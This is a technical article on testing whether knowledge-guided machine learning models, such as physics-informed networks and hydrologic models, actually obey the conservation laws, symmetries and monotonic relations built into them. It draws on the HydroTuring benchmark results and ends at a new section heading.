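# Detecting mismatches between intended prior knowledge and what a trained model computes

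## How knowledge is put into a model, and what counts as a mismatch

In machine learning, prior knowledge is what people know about a problem before they train a model. It may be an equation, a conservation law, a logical rule or a causal structure. Researchers build it into models because data are scarce, because the model has to respect natural laws or safety rules, or because they want to interpret the result. A knowledge-guided model is any learned model whose loss, architecture, inputs or training data people have shaped with prior knowledge. Training mostly selects for a good fit to the data, however, and a model can fit well while breaking the built-in knowledge, bypassing it or giving its terms another meaning. Detecting these mismatches requires a specification, which is the prior knowledge written in a form that can be checked, and a way to compare it with what the trained model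 computes.

### The leaky bucket

A rainfall-runoff model predicts a river's flow from the weather. In a synthetic experiment in *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two very simple ones to the same daily flow record. Both models treat the catchment (the land that drains into the river) as a bucket that rain fills and that evaporation and runoff empty. One model conserves water exactly, while the other sends 15% of the water it receives to a sink that never appears in its outputs. Neither is a neural network, so the problem described below is not specific to deep learning.

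The conserving bucket reached a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.97 and the leaky one 0.93. This is a standard score in hydrology, and Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Technical note*, explain it as a comparison with a very crude forecast, the long-term mean flow repeated every day:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(q_{\text{obs}}(t) - q_{\text{sim}}(t)\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(q_{\text{obs}}(t) - \bar{q}_{\text{obs}}\right)^2}$$

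Here $q_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed flow, $q_{\text{sim}}$ the simulated flow and $\bar{q}_{\text{obs}}$ the observed mean. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does only as well as the observed mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good, and both buckets score well above that.

Simple arithmetic helps explain this leniency. If a river's flow has a standard deviation equal to its mean, a model that gets the timing and shape of every flood right but puts every flow 15% too low still scores 0.955, because its mean squared error is only 4.5% of the flow's variance. Fitting can hide more of the error, because the other parameters can make up for some of the lost water. A gap of 0.04 between two models would also not cause concern in practice. Gründemann and colleagues point out that such scores mix the quality of the model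 with the variability of the river, that a few days can account for much of the total error, and that the uncertainty from the choice of years is often larger than the difference between models.

Hydrologists call the underlying problem equifinality, meaning that several different internal structures fit the same data equally well. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, took the term partly from the study of landforms, where different processes and histories can produce similar hills and valleys, so the shape alone does not identify the cause. He argues that environmental models have the same problem and that a better search for the best-fitting model will not solve it. The model that appears to fit best can change with the calibration data, and many very different models fit nearly as well. Making a model more realistic can make the problem worse, because each added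 process brings parameters to calibrate, often without new measurements to calibrate them against. Even a mathematically perfect model would have alternatives that could not be rejected, because the rainfall data that drive it and the flow data used to test it both contain errors.

Li and colleagues estimate roughly how few of a catchment's possible conditions a flow record covers. They describe the catchment's condition by six variables, such as temperature and the water held in soil and snow, and divide each into ten ranges, which gives a million combinations. Forty years of daily data can cover at most 1.5% of them. This figure overstates the gap somewhat, since many of the combinations never occur in nature, but the record still leaves some realistic conditions untested. Two models can therefore agree over the whole record and differ in a warmer climate or a larger flood. A neural network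 has far more adjustable parameters than a bucket model, so there is little reason to expect a good fit to determine its internal workings any better.

### Routes by which knowledge enters

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result. These intermediate results are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. This memory helps in predicting river flow, because today's flow depends on snow that fell months ago. LSTMs now support operational flood forecasts.

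von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed the ways of adding prior knowledge to such models. The simplest to describe is a penalty in the loss. In a lake, water at a greater depth must be at least as dense as the water above it. A modeller who wants a network to respect this adds a term that is zero when the predicted densities are in the right order and grows with the size of any violation. The whole loss then has the form

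$$\lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i)$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ compares its predictions with the measurements $y_i$, $R$ discourages needless complexity and $L_k$ measures violations of the knowledge. The three weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. Since $L_k$ does not contain $y_i$, the modeller can compute it for depths and days on which nobody took a measurement.

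A constraint in the architecture instead restricts which functions the network can represent. A mass-conserving network, for example, keeps explicit stores of water, and its arithmetic only lets water stay in a store or leave through a declared exit, so no setting of the weights can create or destroy water.

Logical knowledge often enters through a symbolic rule layer. One rule in the survey states that an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird. In a knowledge-based neural network, a design from the 1990s, the engineer gives each condition and each conclusion its own unit and connects them with positive weights, or negative ones where the rule contains a "not". Training then refines the weights, so the rule is a starting point that the data can overwrite. Other designs keep the rule fixed and leave the network only the job of recognising "flies" and "lays eggs" in a picture. (The rule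 is also wrong about butterflies. When a model departs from a specification, the specification may be the party at fault.)

A hybrid model joins a learned part, usually a neural network, to a physical part made of fixed equations. In a river model, the network might set how fast the soil drains, while the equations of a bucket model turn rain into flow. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal of hybrid models as better prediction while remaining interpretable to people.

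Researchers can also put knowledge into a model by training it on simulated data. For example, a heat model of a lake can produce temperatures for days without measurements, and a network can train on these as if they were observations. Some researchers instead give the network the simulated temperature as an extra input. Von Rueden and colleagues note that the network may then learn the simulation's systematic error rather than the physical process. In that case, the system still includes the physical equations through the simulation, but the network has learned a correction to them.

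Their survey also lists a way to use knowledge after training, which is to check the finished model's predictions against known constraints and discard or flag those that fail. This check can use the same measure of violation that served as a penalty. Most methods for detecting a mismatch build on this idea, and they differ in how much of the model's internal computation they examine.

### Four kinds of mismatch

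Suppose a taxi firm trains a network to predict fares. The tariff is €4 plus €2 per kilometre. The firm gives the network the tariff and each trip's start, destination and duration, and trains it on old receipts. It designed the network so that one internal quantity should be the distance, and the network applies the tariff to that quantity.

In a *mismatch of behaviour*, the outputs break the specification on some inputs. For example, if the training receipts cover city trips, the predicted fare might level off at €90 for a ride of 80 kilometres, when the tariff gives €164. Such failures tend to occur on inputs unlike the training data, which are called "out of distribution". The outputs alone can reveal them, either through a direct comparison with the tariff or through a behavioural test, which is a controlled change to the input with a stated requirement on the output. For instance, making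 the trip one kilometre longer and holding the rest fixed should add €2 to the fare. The leaky bucket is also a mismatch of behaviour, provided that the model reports enough to check its water budget, because the change in storage does not equal rain minus evaporation minus runoff. This check is impossible if the model reports only streamflow.

Now suppose the fares are right, but the internal quantity labelled "distance" tracks the duration of the trip. If the city's traffic always moves at 30 kilometres an hour, two minutes correspond to one kilometre, so the error stays hidden until a traffic jam. In a *mismatch of content* like this one, an internal quantity does not have the meaning that the specification gives it. Finding it requires examining the network's activations. An investigator can compare the internal value with true distances, or train a readout probe, a small model that predicts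 a quantity from the activations. Either way, the comparison must include trips on which distance and duration are not proportional, since on ordinary trips each predicts the other.

A model's outputs are weak evidence of what its internal quantities represent. Li and colleagues concede that a model could balance the water budget by including a store of water that does not exist. Rule-based systems can have a similar problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model satisfies the rules and predicts the correct labels while its concepts have the wrong meaning. A variable's name can also mislead, even when it is chosen in good faith. Beven gives the example of soil moisture, which a model may average over several metres of ground while an instrument measures it in a small sample, so the same name refers to two different quantities.

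A *mismatch of procedure* is harder to see because the outputs are right and only the steps are wrong. The taxi network might store the usual fare for each pair of districts and return it without multiplying anything by a distance. An investigator can expose this with an intervention, which means changing an internal activation and observing how the output changes. If raising the internal distance by one kilometre does not change the fare, the network is not applying the tariff to that distance.

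*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known case from image recognition, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that identified horses in photographs. The network relied on the horse in some pictures, on a printed source tag in others, and on poles in the background in still others. The researchers found this with maps that estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. Each map covers one picture and a person has to interpret it, so the maps suggest a wrong procedure more than they prove one. Changing the input would also have exposed the problem, because the network would miss horses when the tag was removed and report horses where there were only poles. Some wrong procedures therefore show up as mismatches of behaviour once someone thinks of the right input, but an investigator who does not suspect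 the tag has little reason to remove it.

The remaining kind is *unused knowledge*, which is present in the model but makes no difference to what it computes. After training on enough receipts, the taxi network may encode €2 per kilometre in its weights and no longer use the tariff that the firm supplies as an input. Every fare is correct, and the internal distance may be correct too. The test is to replace the tariff with a false one, such as €5 per kilometre, or with random numbers, and see whether the predictions change. For knowledge that entered through the loss or the training data, the equivalent test is to train the model again with false knowledge and compare the two versions.

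These kinds of mismatch overlap. The network that looks up fares by district follows the wrong procedure and leaves the tariff unused, and its behaviour will also be wrong as soon as the firm opens a new district. But we can infer little about the other kinds of evidence from a good result on one.

### Supplied, obeyed, used

Descriptions of knowledge-guided models often fail to distinguish whether someone supplied the knowledge, whether the model's behavior is consistent with it, and whether the model uses it.

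Reading the code shows whether the knowledge was supplied, but not whether the trained model satisfies it. A penalty competes with the fit to the data, and if its weight is small or the data conflict with it, training will produce a compromise that breaks the law a little everywhere or badly in a few places. The penalty also acts only at the inputs where training evaluates it. An architectural constraint is much firmer, but it covers only the law that the designer wrote into it. Li and colleagues found that mass-conserving networks balanced their water budgets almost exactly and still failed other physical tests.

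A model can also follow a law that was never built into it. If the training data come from a system that follows the law, a flexible model will learn to follow it approximately, at least near those data. So when a physics-guided network respects a conservation law, the added physics may have contributed nothing. The only way to find out is to compare the network with one that was given no physics or the wrong physics.

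Whether a model uses the knowledge it was given depends on what would happen if that knowledge were different, which the design does not show. In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, Meskhidze compares two projects in astronomy and cosmology, one that put physical principles into the training and one that put them into the architecture. Both improved prediction and efficiency. She argues that only the architectural approach made the algorithm more interpretable, because putting physics into the training does not by itself show what the trained network computes. She adds that even when scientists are sure the data and the target are linked, they still have to find out whether the network relies on that link.

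Her argument about training seems right. The case for architecture needs more caution, because a component named after a physical quantity can carry a different one, as the taxi network's "distance" does. Even in a hybrid model, which literally uses its physical equations for every prediction, the learned part can adjust the inputs to those equations until the equations hardly constrain the result.

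## Measuring violations of an equation, a symmetry or a monotonic relation

A measure of violation, such as the penalty for water density in a lake, can also test a trained network. It is calculated only from the network's outputs, and sometimes their derivatives, so it detects mismatches in behaviour. How much it reveals depends on the kind of law and the inputs the investigator tests.

### The residual of an equation

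A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. To test a network against one, the investigator puts the network's output in place of the unknown quantity and computes what is left over. This remainder is the residual. The convection equation, for example, describes a pattern that moves at a constant speed $\beta$ without changing shape. Its residual is

$$r(x,t) = \frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial t} + \beta\, \frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial x}$$

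where $\hat u(x,t)$ is the network's output at position $x$ and time $t$. The true solution has a residual of zero everywhere. Software can compute both derivatives by applying the chain rule through the network's layers, so the test requires no measurements.

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, is a network that people train to make such a residual small. It takes a position and a time as inputs and returns the value of the solution there. Its loss usually has the form

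$$\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f} r(x_i,t_i)^2 + \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{j=1}^{N_0}\left(\hat u(x_j,0)-u_0(x_j)\right)^2 + L_B$$

The first term averages the squared residual over a chosen set of places and times, called collocation points. The second term compares the output with the known starting state $u_0$, and the third, $L_B$, measures violations of the conditions at the edges of the domain. The last two terms select one of the equation's many solutions. The loss may contain no measured data, in which case the network just solves the equation.

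A small residual does not guarantee a small error, even if the residual is small at every point. Consider the equation

$$u' = 5(u-\cos t)-\sin t, \qquad u(0)=1$$

whose solution is $\cos t$. Suppose a network starts at exactly 1 and has a residual of 0.001 at every moment, which makes its loss one millionth. Subtracting the true equation from the one that the network satisfies shows that the error $\delta = \hat u - \cos t$ obeys $\delta' = 5\delta + 0.001$. It follows that

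$$\delta(t) = 0.0002\left(e^{5t}-1\right)$$

At $t=2$ the network returns 3.99 instead of −0.42, an error of about 4.4. The equation amplifies every departure from the solution, including the tiny ones that the residual keeps adding. If we replace the 5 with −5, the solution is still $\cos t$, but the equation damps departures and the same residual never causes an error above 0.0002.

This property of an equation is called its stability. *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2020) proves a general bound on the error, which is small if the training loss is low, there are enough collocation points and the equation is stable. The modeller can improve only the first two conditions, because stability is a property of the equation. A stability estimate, where one exists, turns a bound on the residual into a bound on the error. In the example, a residual that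 never exceeds $\varepsilon$ causes an error of at most $4405\,\varepsilon$ at $t=2$, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 there requires a residual below about 0.0000023 throughout.

The conversion does not require the true solution, so it can be used on unsolved problems. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) bounds the error from above by combining stability estimates with guaranteed bounds on the residual and on the boundary and initial values. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) adds a lower bound, which can show that a network's error is at least a certain size. However, a separate stability estimate has to be derived for each equation.

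### A wave that disappears

The standard example of a PINN with a misleading loss uses the convection equation. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, used a sine wave as the initial condition on a periodic domain, so the exact solution is $\sin(x-\beta t)$. They trained a network with four layers of 50 units on random collocation points, tried a wide range of learning rates and averaged the errors over at least ten runs. Their relative error is the size of the difference between the network's output and the true solution, divided by the size of the true solution.

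| Speed $\beta$ | Relative error, ordinary training | Relative error, gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 0.98% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

A network that returned zero everywhere would have an error of 100%, so the ordinary networks at high speeds had learned almost nothing. For the gradual training, Krishnapriyan and colleagues started with a slow wave and raised the speed in steps. The much lower errors show that the network could represent the solution and that ordinary training had failed to find it. They concluded that the physics term makes the loss hard to minimise and that the optimiser gets stuck in a poor local minimum.

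The failed networks typically reproduce the wave near the start, but their output then fades to zero. A solution that is zero everywhere satisfies the convection equation and the boundary conditions exactly, and only the initial condition rules it out. The network therefore needs to violate the equation only in the narrow band of time in which the wave fades.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later questioned the explanation from local minima in *FP64 is All You Need*. They trained networks on the equation with $\beta=50$ from 2,000 random starting points, and all of them failed. They then continued training a failed network in double precision, which stores numbers to about 16 significant digits instead of 7. The loss fell a little further, without rising along the way, and the error fell steeply. This is good evidence that no barrier separated the failed network from the solution. They blame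 the optimiser, L-BFGS, whose usual stopping threshold is finer than single precision can resolve, so training stops too early. Double precision reduced the relative error from 76% to 0.7%.

In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) found a different cause, overfitting to the collocation points, by evaluating the residual at 10,000 random points not used in training. In the failed networks, the loss was low at the collocation points and high at the new ones, and plots of the residual dipped exactly at the collocation points and rose between them. Double precision did not prevent this. On a wave equation, it had worked with 10,201 points inside the domain but failed with 144. When they added a penalty on the slope of the residual, which discourages isolated dips, 144 points were enough. For convection at $\beta=50$, this penalty and double precision together gave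 a relative error of 0.0005% with 800 points in total. The double-precision network of Xu and colleagues had used 10,403 points, but the two networks also differed in size and training, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

Both causes seem to be real. In *On the convergence of PINNs*, Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) had already warned that ordinary training can overfit systematically, and recommended regularisation. Andersen and Matsubara, however, found that the loss on the Allen-Cahn equation stayed high at both old and new points until they switched to double precision. The benefit of precision also depends on the optimiser. *PINNeval* (2026), which tests PINNs on nine equations, reports that with another optimiser, SOAP, double precision left the error of a standard network essentially unchanged or slightly higher. This would be expected if the problem lies in the stopping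 rule of L-BFGS.

Specialised training can now make residuals far smaller. Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, looked for solutions of fluid equations whose gradients become infinite in a finite time. The slightest disturbance destroys an unstable solution, so a simulation that steps forward in time will drift away from it. They rewrote the equations in coordinates that shrink with the singularity, so that it keeps a fixed shape, and trained small networks to represent that shape. The architecture enforced the known symmetries and the behaviour at infinity. Most of the reduction in residuals came from an optimiser that needs a lot of computation and was practical only because the networks had at most tens of thousands of weights. For some solutions, a second network then learned to correct the first network's remaining error.

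On a dense validation grid, the largest residuals were around $10^{-13}$ for two solutions of a simplified one-dimensional model, close to the limit of double precision. For the Boussinesq equations, which describe buoyant flow, the largest residuals were between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, whereas earlier PINN work on these equations had an error of about $10^{-3}$. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) extends this accuracy to solutions with steeper gradients. Mathematicians want such precision for computer-assisted proofs, which use an approximate solution to prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

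Besides measuring the residual, Wang and colleagues counted the independent ways in which a small disturbance to each solution would grow. They found one for the first unstable solution, two for the second and so on, as expected from theory. A fourth unstable solution of the Boussinesq equations remained a candidate because they could not reliably determine its accuracy. They stress that they are searching for particular solutions and do not recommend PINNs as general solvers. Their results show that a PINN can satisfy an equation almost perfectly when experts design it for that equation, but are little evidence of how well a PINN with default settings would satisfy it.

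### Symmetries

A symmetry specifies how the output should change when the input changes in a certain way. If we rotate a molecule, for example, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it, while its energy should stay the same. A function $f$ is equivariant if $f(gx) = g f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every transformation $g$ in the specified set. Where the output should not change at all, as with the energy, $g$ leaves the output alone and the property is called invariance. The relative equivariance error is

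$$\frac{\lVert f(gx) - g f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

For instance, suppose the predicted forces have an overall size of 10, and rotating the molecule before the prediction instead of rotating the forces afterwards changes them by 0.2. The error is then 2%. Nobody has to know the true forces, so the test works on molecules that no one has measured. For the same reason, it cannot establish that the predictions are right. A network that gives every molecule the same energy is perfectly invariant and useless. (Logical rules have a similar weakness, since a model can satisfy some of them trivially.)

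The investigator also has to choose which transformations to test, and a convenient choice can hide violations. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting an image by a whole number of pixels shifts the filter's output by the same amount. But the image is a grid of samples from a continuous scene, and a real camera can move by half a pixel. Many layers create or retain detail too fine for their grid, which then appears as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing. When the scene moves, this pattern moves by the wrong amount and sometimes in the wrong direction. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows that tests with whole-pixel shifts miss these errors entirely.

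Their own measure uses infinitely small transformations. Let $g_t$ be a rotation by the angle $t$. The Lie derivative of the network is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \left.\frac{d}{dt}\right|_{t=0} g_t^{-1} f(g_t x)$$

The formula rotates the input, applies the network and rotates the output back. For an equivariant network, the result does not depend on $t$, so its derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the average of $\lVert \mathcal{L}f(x)\rVert^2$ over the data, divided by the number of outputs. By the chain rule, the Lie derivative splits into a contribution from each layer. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from the layers that shrink the image and from the nonlinear functions between layers.

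Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate classifiers had smaller equivariance errors under small shifts. Among classifiers of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and have much less of this symmetry built in. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than a filter designed to suppress aliasing did. Building a symmetry into an architecture therefore does not ensure that the trained network has it, and a network can learn a symmetry that was not built in.

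What a network learns in this way may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. The errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. A small error on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to the error on medical scans, which needs to be measured separately.

If the Lie derivative is zero at every input and in every direction of change, the function is equivariant under every large transformation that can be built from small ones. In practice, investigators average it over some images and find a value above zero, which does not determine how the function will respond to a large rotation. Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of up to ten pixels, so the local measure is informative at least that far. The Lie derivative cannot test for mirror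 symmetry, because no sequence of small changes turns an image into its reflection.

### Monotonic relations

Regulators and experts often require an output to move in only one direction as an input rises. A credit model, for example, should not lower its estimate of risk when the applicant's debts rise. A model $f$ is increasing in an input if raising that input while holding the others fixed never lowers $f$. A violation is a pair of points that breaks this rule, and its size is the drop in $f$.

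Consider a tiny network with one input between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x - 3\max(0,\,x-0.5) + 3\max(0,\,x-0.501)$$

Suppose a function on $[0, 1]$ is meant to be increasing, but it falls with slope −2 between 0.5 and 0.501 and rises with slope 1 everywhere else. Testing at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on detects no violation, because each value is higher than the one before. Random sampling does little better. Both points of a violating pair must lie between 0.498 and 0.503, so fewer than one in 40,000 uniformly random pairs violates monotonicity. If $n$ random pairs contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about $3/n$ of such pairs. This bound holds only for the distribution from which the pairs were drawn, and it does not limit the size of the violations.

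A directed search for violations can be posed as an optimisation problem. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) does this at a given data point by changing only the monotonic inputs to find the worst violation. A gradient-based optimiser can solve such problems approximately and quickly. If it finds a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity, running the network on both confirms the violation. If it finds none, a violation may still exist, because the search may have started in the wrong place.

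Formal verification covers the whole region. The method relies on units that compute $\max(0, z)$, called ReLUs, because a network of such units is made of linear pieces. A solver treats each unit as a choice between two linear cases, on and off, and checks whether any combination of cases permits a violating pair. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to encode this check for a standard solver. If the solver proves that no such pair exists for any of the specified inputs, the network is monotonic in all of them. The tiny network above has only three linear pieces, and the one with slope −2 gives a violation.

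The difficulty is the number of cases. Fifty units allow up to $2^{50}$ on-off patterns, about a thousand trillion, although solvers can rule out most of them in groups. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out all violations for every network. The check is as hard as proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer, so the same solvers can do both. It is harder for networks with smooth S-shaped units. A verifier can replace these units with piecewise linear bounds, but with loose bounds it may fail to certify a network that is monotonic.

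For this reason, engineers often prefer an architecture that can only represent monotonic functions. They can also use the solver to find violations during training and correct them. Either way, the guarantee covers only the declared inputs and region. A credit model guaranteed to be monotonic for debts up to €100,000 may not be monotonic above that.

### Tolerances and independent tests

Trained networks rarely satisfy a law exactly, so investigators have to decide how large a violation matters. A threshold on the raw residual is arbitrary because the residual's size depends on how the equation is written. Dividing the convection equation by 50 leaves its solutions unchanged but divides the squared residual by 2,500. Comparing the residual with the size of the equation's own terms removes this dependence, but a small relative residual can still accompany a large error. The failed single-precision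 networks of Xu and colleagues had an average loss of 0.0133. If the terms of the loss had equal weight, the typical residual was at most 0.12, while each of the two terms in the convection equation has a typical size of 35 in the true solution. The networks therefore violated the equation by about 0.3% but had an error of 76%.

The user does better to start from the error that the application can tolerate and work back to the size of violation to allow, as the stability estimate made possible for the equation with solution $\cos t$. For monotonicity, the user can set the verifier to ignore drops below a chosen size. The tiny network's output never falls by more than 0.002, which may not matter for a risk score that a bank rounds to two decimals. Local equivariance error needs similar care because it depends on the scale of the outputs. For example, halving every output of a classifier reduces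 the error to a quarter but leaves the top choice unchanged.

A test that repeats a penalty from training is also weak evidence that the network obeys the law away from the collocation points, because the optimiser has already reduced that penalty, including by producing the dips that Andersen and Matsubara found at those points. Evaluating the residual at new points can reveal the dips but not instability. The network with a constant residual of 0.001 passes at every new point and is still badly wrong. A complete proof of monotonicity covers every input in the region, so unsampled points are not a problem, even if the same solver guided the training.

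For equations, a stronger test checks a consequence of the law that was not included in the loss. In the convection problem, the wave moves without changing shape, so the integral of $u^2$ over the domain keeps its starting value, which is $\pi$ for the sine wave. A network whose output has faded to zero gives an integral near zero and fails this test, which does not require the exact solution.

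## Controlled experiments on the model's responses

Much expert knowledge gives the direction of a change, or a limit on its size, but not the resulting value. For example, a hydrologist can say that if the air had been 3 °C warmer last summer, with the same rain, more water would have evaporated and less would have reached the river, even though nobody can look up how much the river would have carried. Behavioural tests use this knowledge by comparing a control run of the model with a run in which one input has changed.

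This method is also called metamorphic testing. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* to supplement the usual comparison with measurements, for conditions in which no measurements exist. Symmetry tests are a special case in which theory specifies exactly how the output should change.

Comparing two runs can also reveal that a model ignores one of its inputs. For example, a river model that never uses the air temperature may still produce a plausible flow and a balanced water budget in every run. The fault only becomes visible when a second run with warmer air gives exactly the same flow.

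### How HydroTuring tests a model

HydroTuring, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, contains 37 tests for hydrologic models. Of these, 24 concern the conservation of water, 7 of energy and 6 of momentum. Eighteen of the 37 compare two or more runs of the same case.

One test checks that the total runoff does not depend on the time step of the weather record. A program generates a month of artificial weather from a random seed and writes it out in steps of a minute, an hour and a day. The model computes the runoff for every step of each version, and the program adds it up over the month. Since every version contains the same rain, the total volumes must agree to within 10%. The model must pass with three different seeds.

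A model written for daily data can easily fail this test. If it treats every input row as one day, it processes 30 days of hourly records as 720 days, so its water stores have about two years to fill and drain. Li and colleagues built a model with this defect to confirm that the test detects it.

Because the program generates new weather for each seed, a model cannot have memorised the cases. The model runs in a sealed container without network access and receives only the weather and a description of the catchment. The pass criteria and tolerances stay outside the container, hidden from the model but not from its developer, who can read the public code and tune a model to the rules. An evaluator can add private tests to prevent this. The program also labels parts of the record, such as the snow season, and can score them separately, because water that a model gains in winter could otherwise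 cancel out water that it loses in summer.

A test can be faulty, so Li and colleagues accept one only after trying it on models with known properties. Of their 77 reference models, 18 obey the relevant law exactly and 59 contain a deliberate defect. Each test has specific exact models it must pass and defective models it must fail on a particular criterion. Across the benchmark, all 116 required passes and all 78 required failures occurred.

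Some of the defects are subtle. One model smooths its runoff over a seven-day window centred on the current day, so every value depends on the weather of the next three days. Another calculates its storage as whatever amount balances the water budget. Its budget therefore always closes, but the storage leaves the physically possible range, and a separate criterion on storage detects this.

The reference models also help to set tolerances. In the main ten-year test of the water budget, the errors of three exact models were below $2.3 \times 10^{-15}$ of the precipitation, whereas the leaky bucket lost 15%. Li and colleagues set the limit at 5%. The largest error among the 22 evaluated models with a reported value was 2.5%, so any limit between 2.6% and 15% would have separated them from the leaky bucket.

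A defect may also appear only in some weather. One reference model cannot produce more than 25 mm of runoff a day. It failed the extreme-rain test with six of ten seeds, so a test with a single seed would miss the defect 40% of the time. The actual test uses three seeds, and 116 of the 120 possible sets of three include at least one that exposes the defect.

These checks show that the tests detect the defects their designers thought of, but not how many other defects the tests would miss.

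### Results for 32 models

Li and colleagues evaluated 32 models, giving 1,184 combinations of model and test. Of these, 474 were passes, 131 were failures, and 579 (49%) have no score. Among the 28 models with scores on at least five tests, only three passed every scored test, and all three are exact reference models. The rules for accepting tests had already required 74 passes from these three models, the same number they recorded, so their perfect record is not an independent finding.

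Every model balanced its water budget over the whole record, but some failed to balance it in individual storms, stored impossible amounts of water or responded wrongly to a changed input. The model xaj kept its overall budget within 2.5% but failed to balance it in 133 of 1,316 storms. Another, summa, stored 20.3 mm of water on a leaf canopy that can hold 2 mm. In 20 of 27 models, withdrawing 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years did not change the water budget.

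Process-based models, which calculate the flow from explicit equations for stores such as soil and snow, passed 302 of their 398 scored tests (76%), and AI-based models passed 98 of 133 (74%). This similarity is weak evidence that purely data-driven models are as physically consistent as process-based ones, because six of the seven AI entries have built-in physics. Five of these are versions of one mass-conserving network, saved at different points in training, and the sixth is a hybrid model. Together, the six passed 93 of 122 tests (76%). The only entry without built-in physics, an LSTM, passed 5 of 11, but those 11 tests include four of the five that models failed most often, so its lower share is also hard to interpret.

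The LSTM comes from the line of models behind a global flood-forecasting system. It failed these six tests:

| Change to the input | Requirement | Result for the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly steps instead of daily ones | Runoff differs by at most 10% of the rain | Differs by 73.8% |
| Largest storm multiplied by up to 10 | At least 10% of the added rain runs off | 7% runs off |
| Two years without rain | Runoff declines | Stays near 0.3 mm a day |
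| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Runoff changes by at least 0.1 mm per mm of change in evaporative demand | Changes by 0.088 mm |
| Rain in place of snow | Runoff differs by at most 5% of the rain | Differs by 8.4% |
| One added storm of 120 mm | No later day has less runoff | Runoff falls by up to 0.18 mm a day |

The LSTM passed five tests. Its predicted runoff did not respond to future rain, became steady under constant weather, stayed within the limits set by the rain, was greater when a storm fell on wet ground, and did not depend on the catchment's area when expressed as a depth.

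Some of these failures are more serious than others. The extreme rain failure is serious because only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain ran off, although the soil of the test catchment can hold at most 320 mm. The warming failure is marginal because runoff changed in the right direction with all five seeds, but the change was smaller than the required minimum with three of them. The hourly data failure depends partly on how the evaluators declared the model. Models that do not support steps shorter than a day are exempt from that test, so the LSTM would have received no score instead of a failure if they had declared it as a daily model.

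The LSTM also may not have received a fair description of the catchment. The evaluators had to derive some of its inputs, such as air pressure, from the artificial weather, and they set many of the catchment's properties to averages from the training data. The results therefore apply to the network with these mock inputs, not to the full forecasting system. Such choices can greatly affect the results. In an early evaluation of the hybrid model, one reasonable choice for a missing property changed two verdicts. More generally, a network trained on real rivers may fail in an invented catchment because it has learned the wrong physics or because the inputs are too unlike its training data, and the test cannot always separate these causes.

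The requirements can also hold for some catchments but not others. Reichert and colleagues point out that a flood wave travels faster when the water is higher, so extra rain can bring the peak forward and lower the flow just after it. The rule that added rain never lowers the flow on a later day probably holds for HydroTuring's catchment of 250 square kilometres, but it could wrongly fail a good model of a long river.

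The LSTM has no score on the other 26 tests, mostly because it does not report evaporation, stored water or heat. It has not passed those tests, and its output could not show a violation of the laws they cover. A developer could raise a model's pass share by reporting fewer variables, so Li and colleagues always give the number of scored tests beside the share. Three models passed every test they were scored on, but each had scores on at most three tests. In the energy tests, 84% of the combinations have no score, so the benchmark provides little evidence on energy so far.

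The mass-conserving network guarantees only the water budget, so its other behaviour depends on training. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang and Gupta, 2026) describes the trainable gates, similar to those of an LSTM, that control the outflow from the network's stores. All five versions balanced the water budget to within 0.001% of the rain, but each failed other tests, from two for the version saved after 27 passes through the training data to six for the version saved after 2,707. In the later version, doubling a storm increased the runoff by 1.17 times the added rain. A balanced budget does not exclude this, because the network can release water that it had already stored.

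### Warmer air

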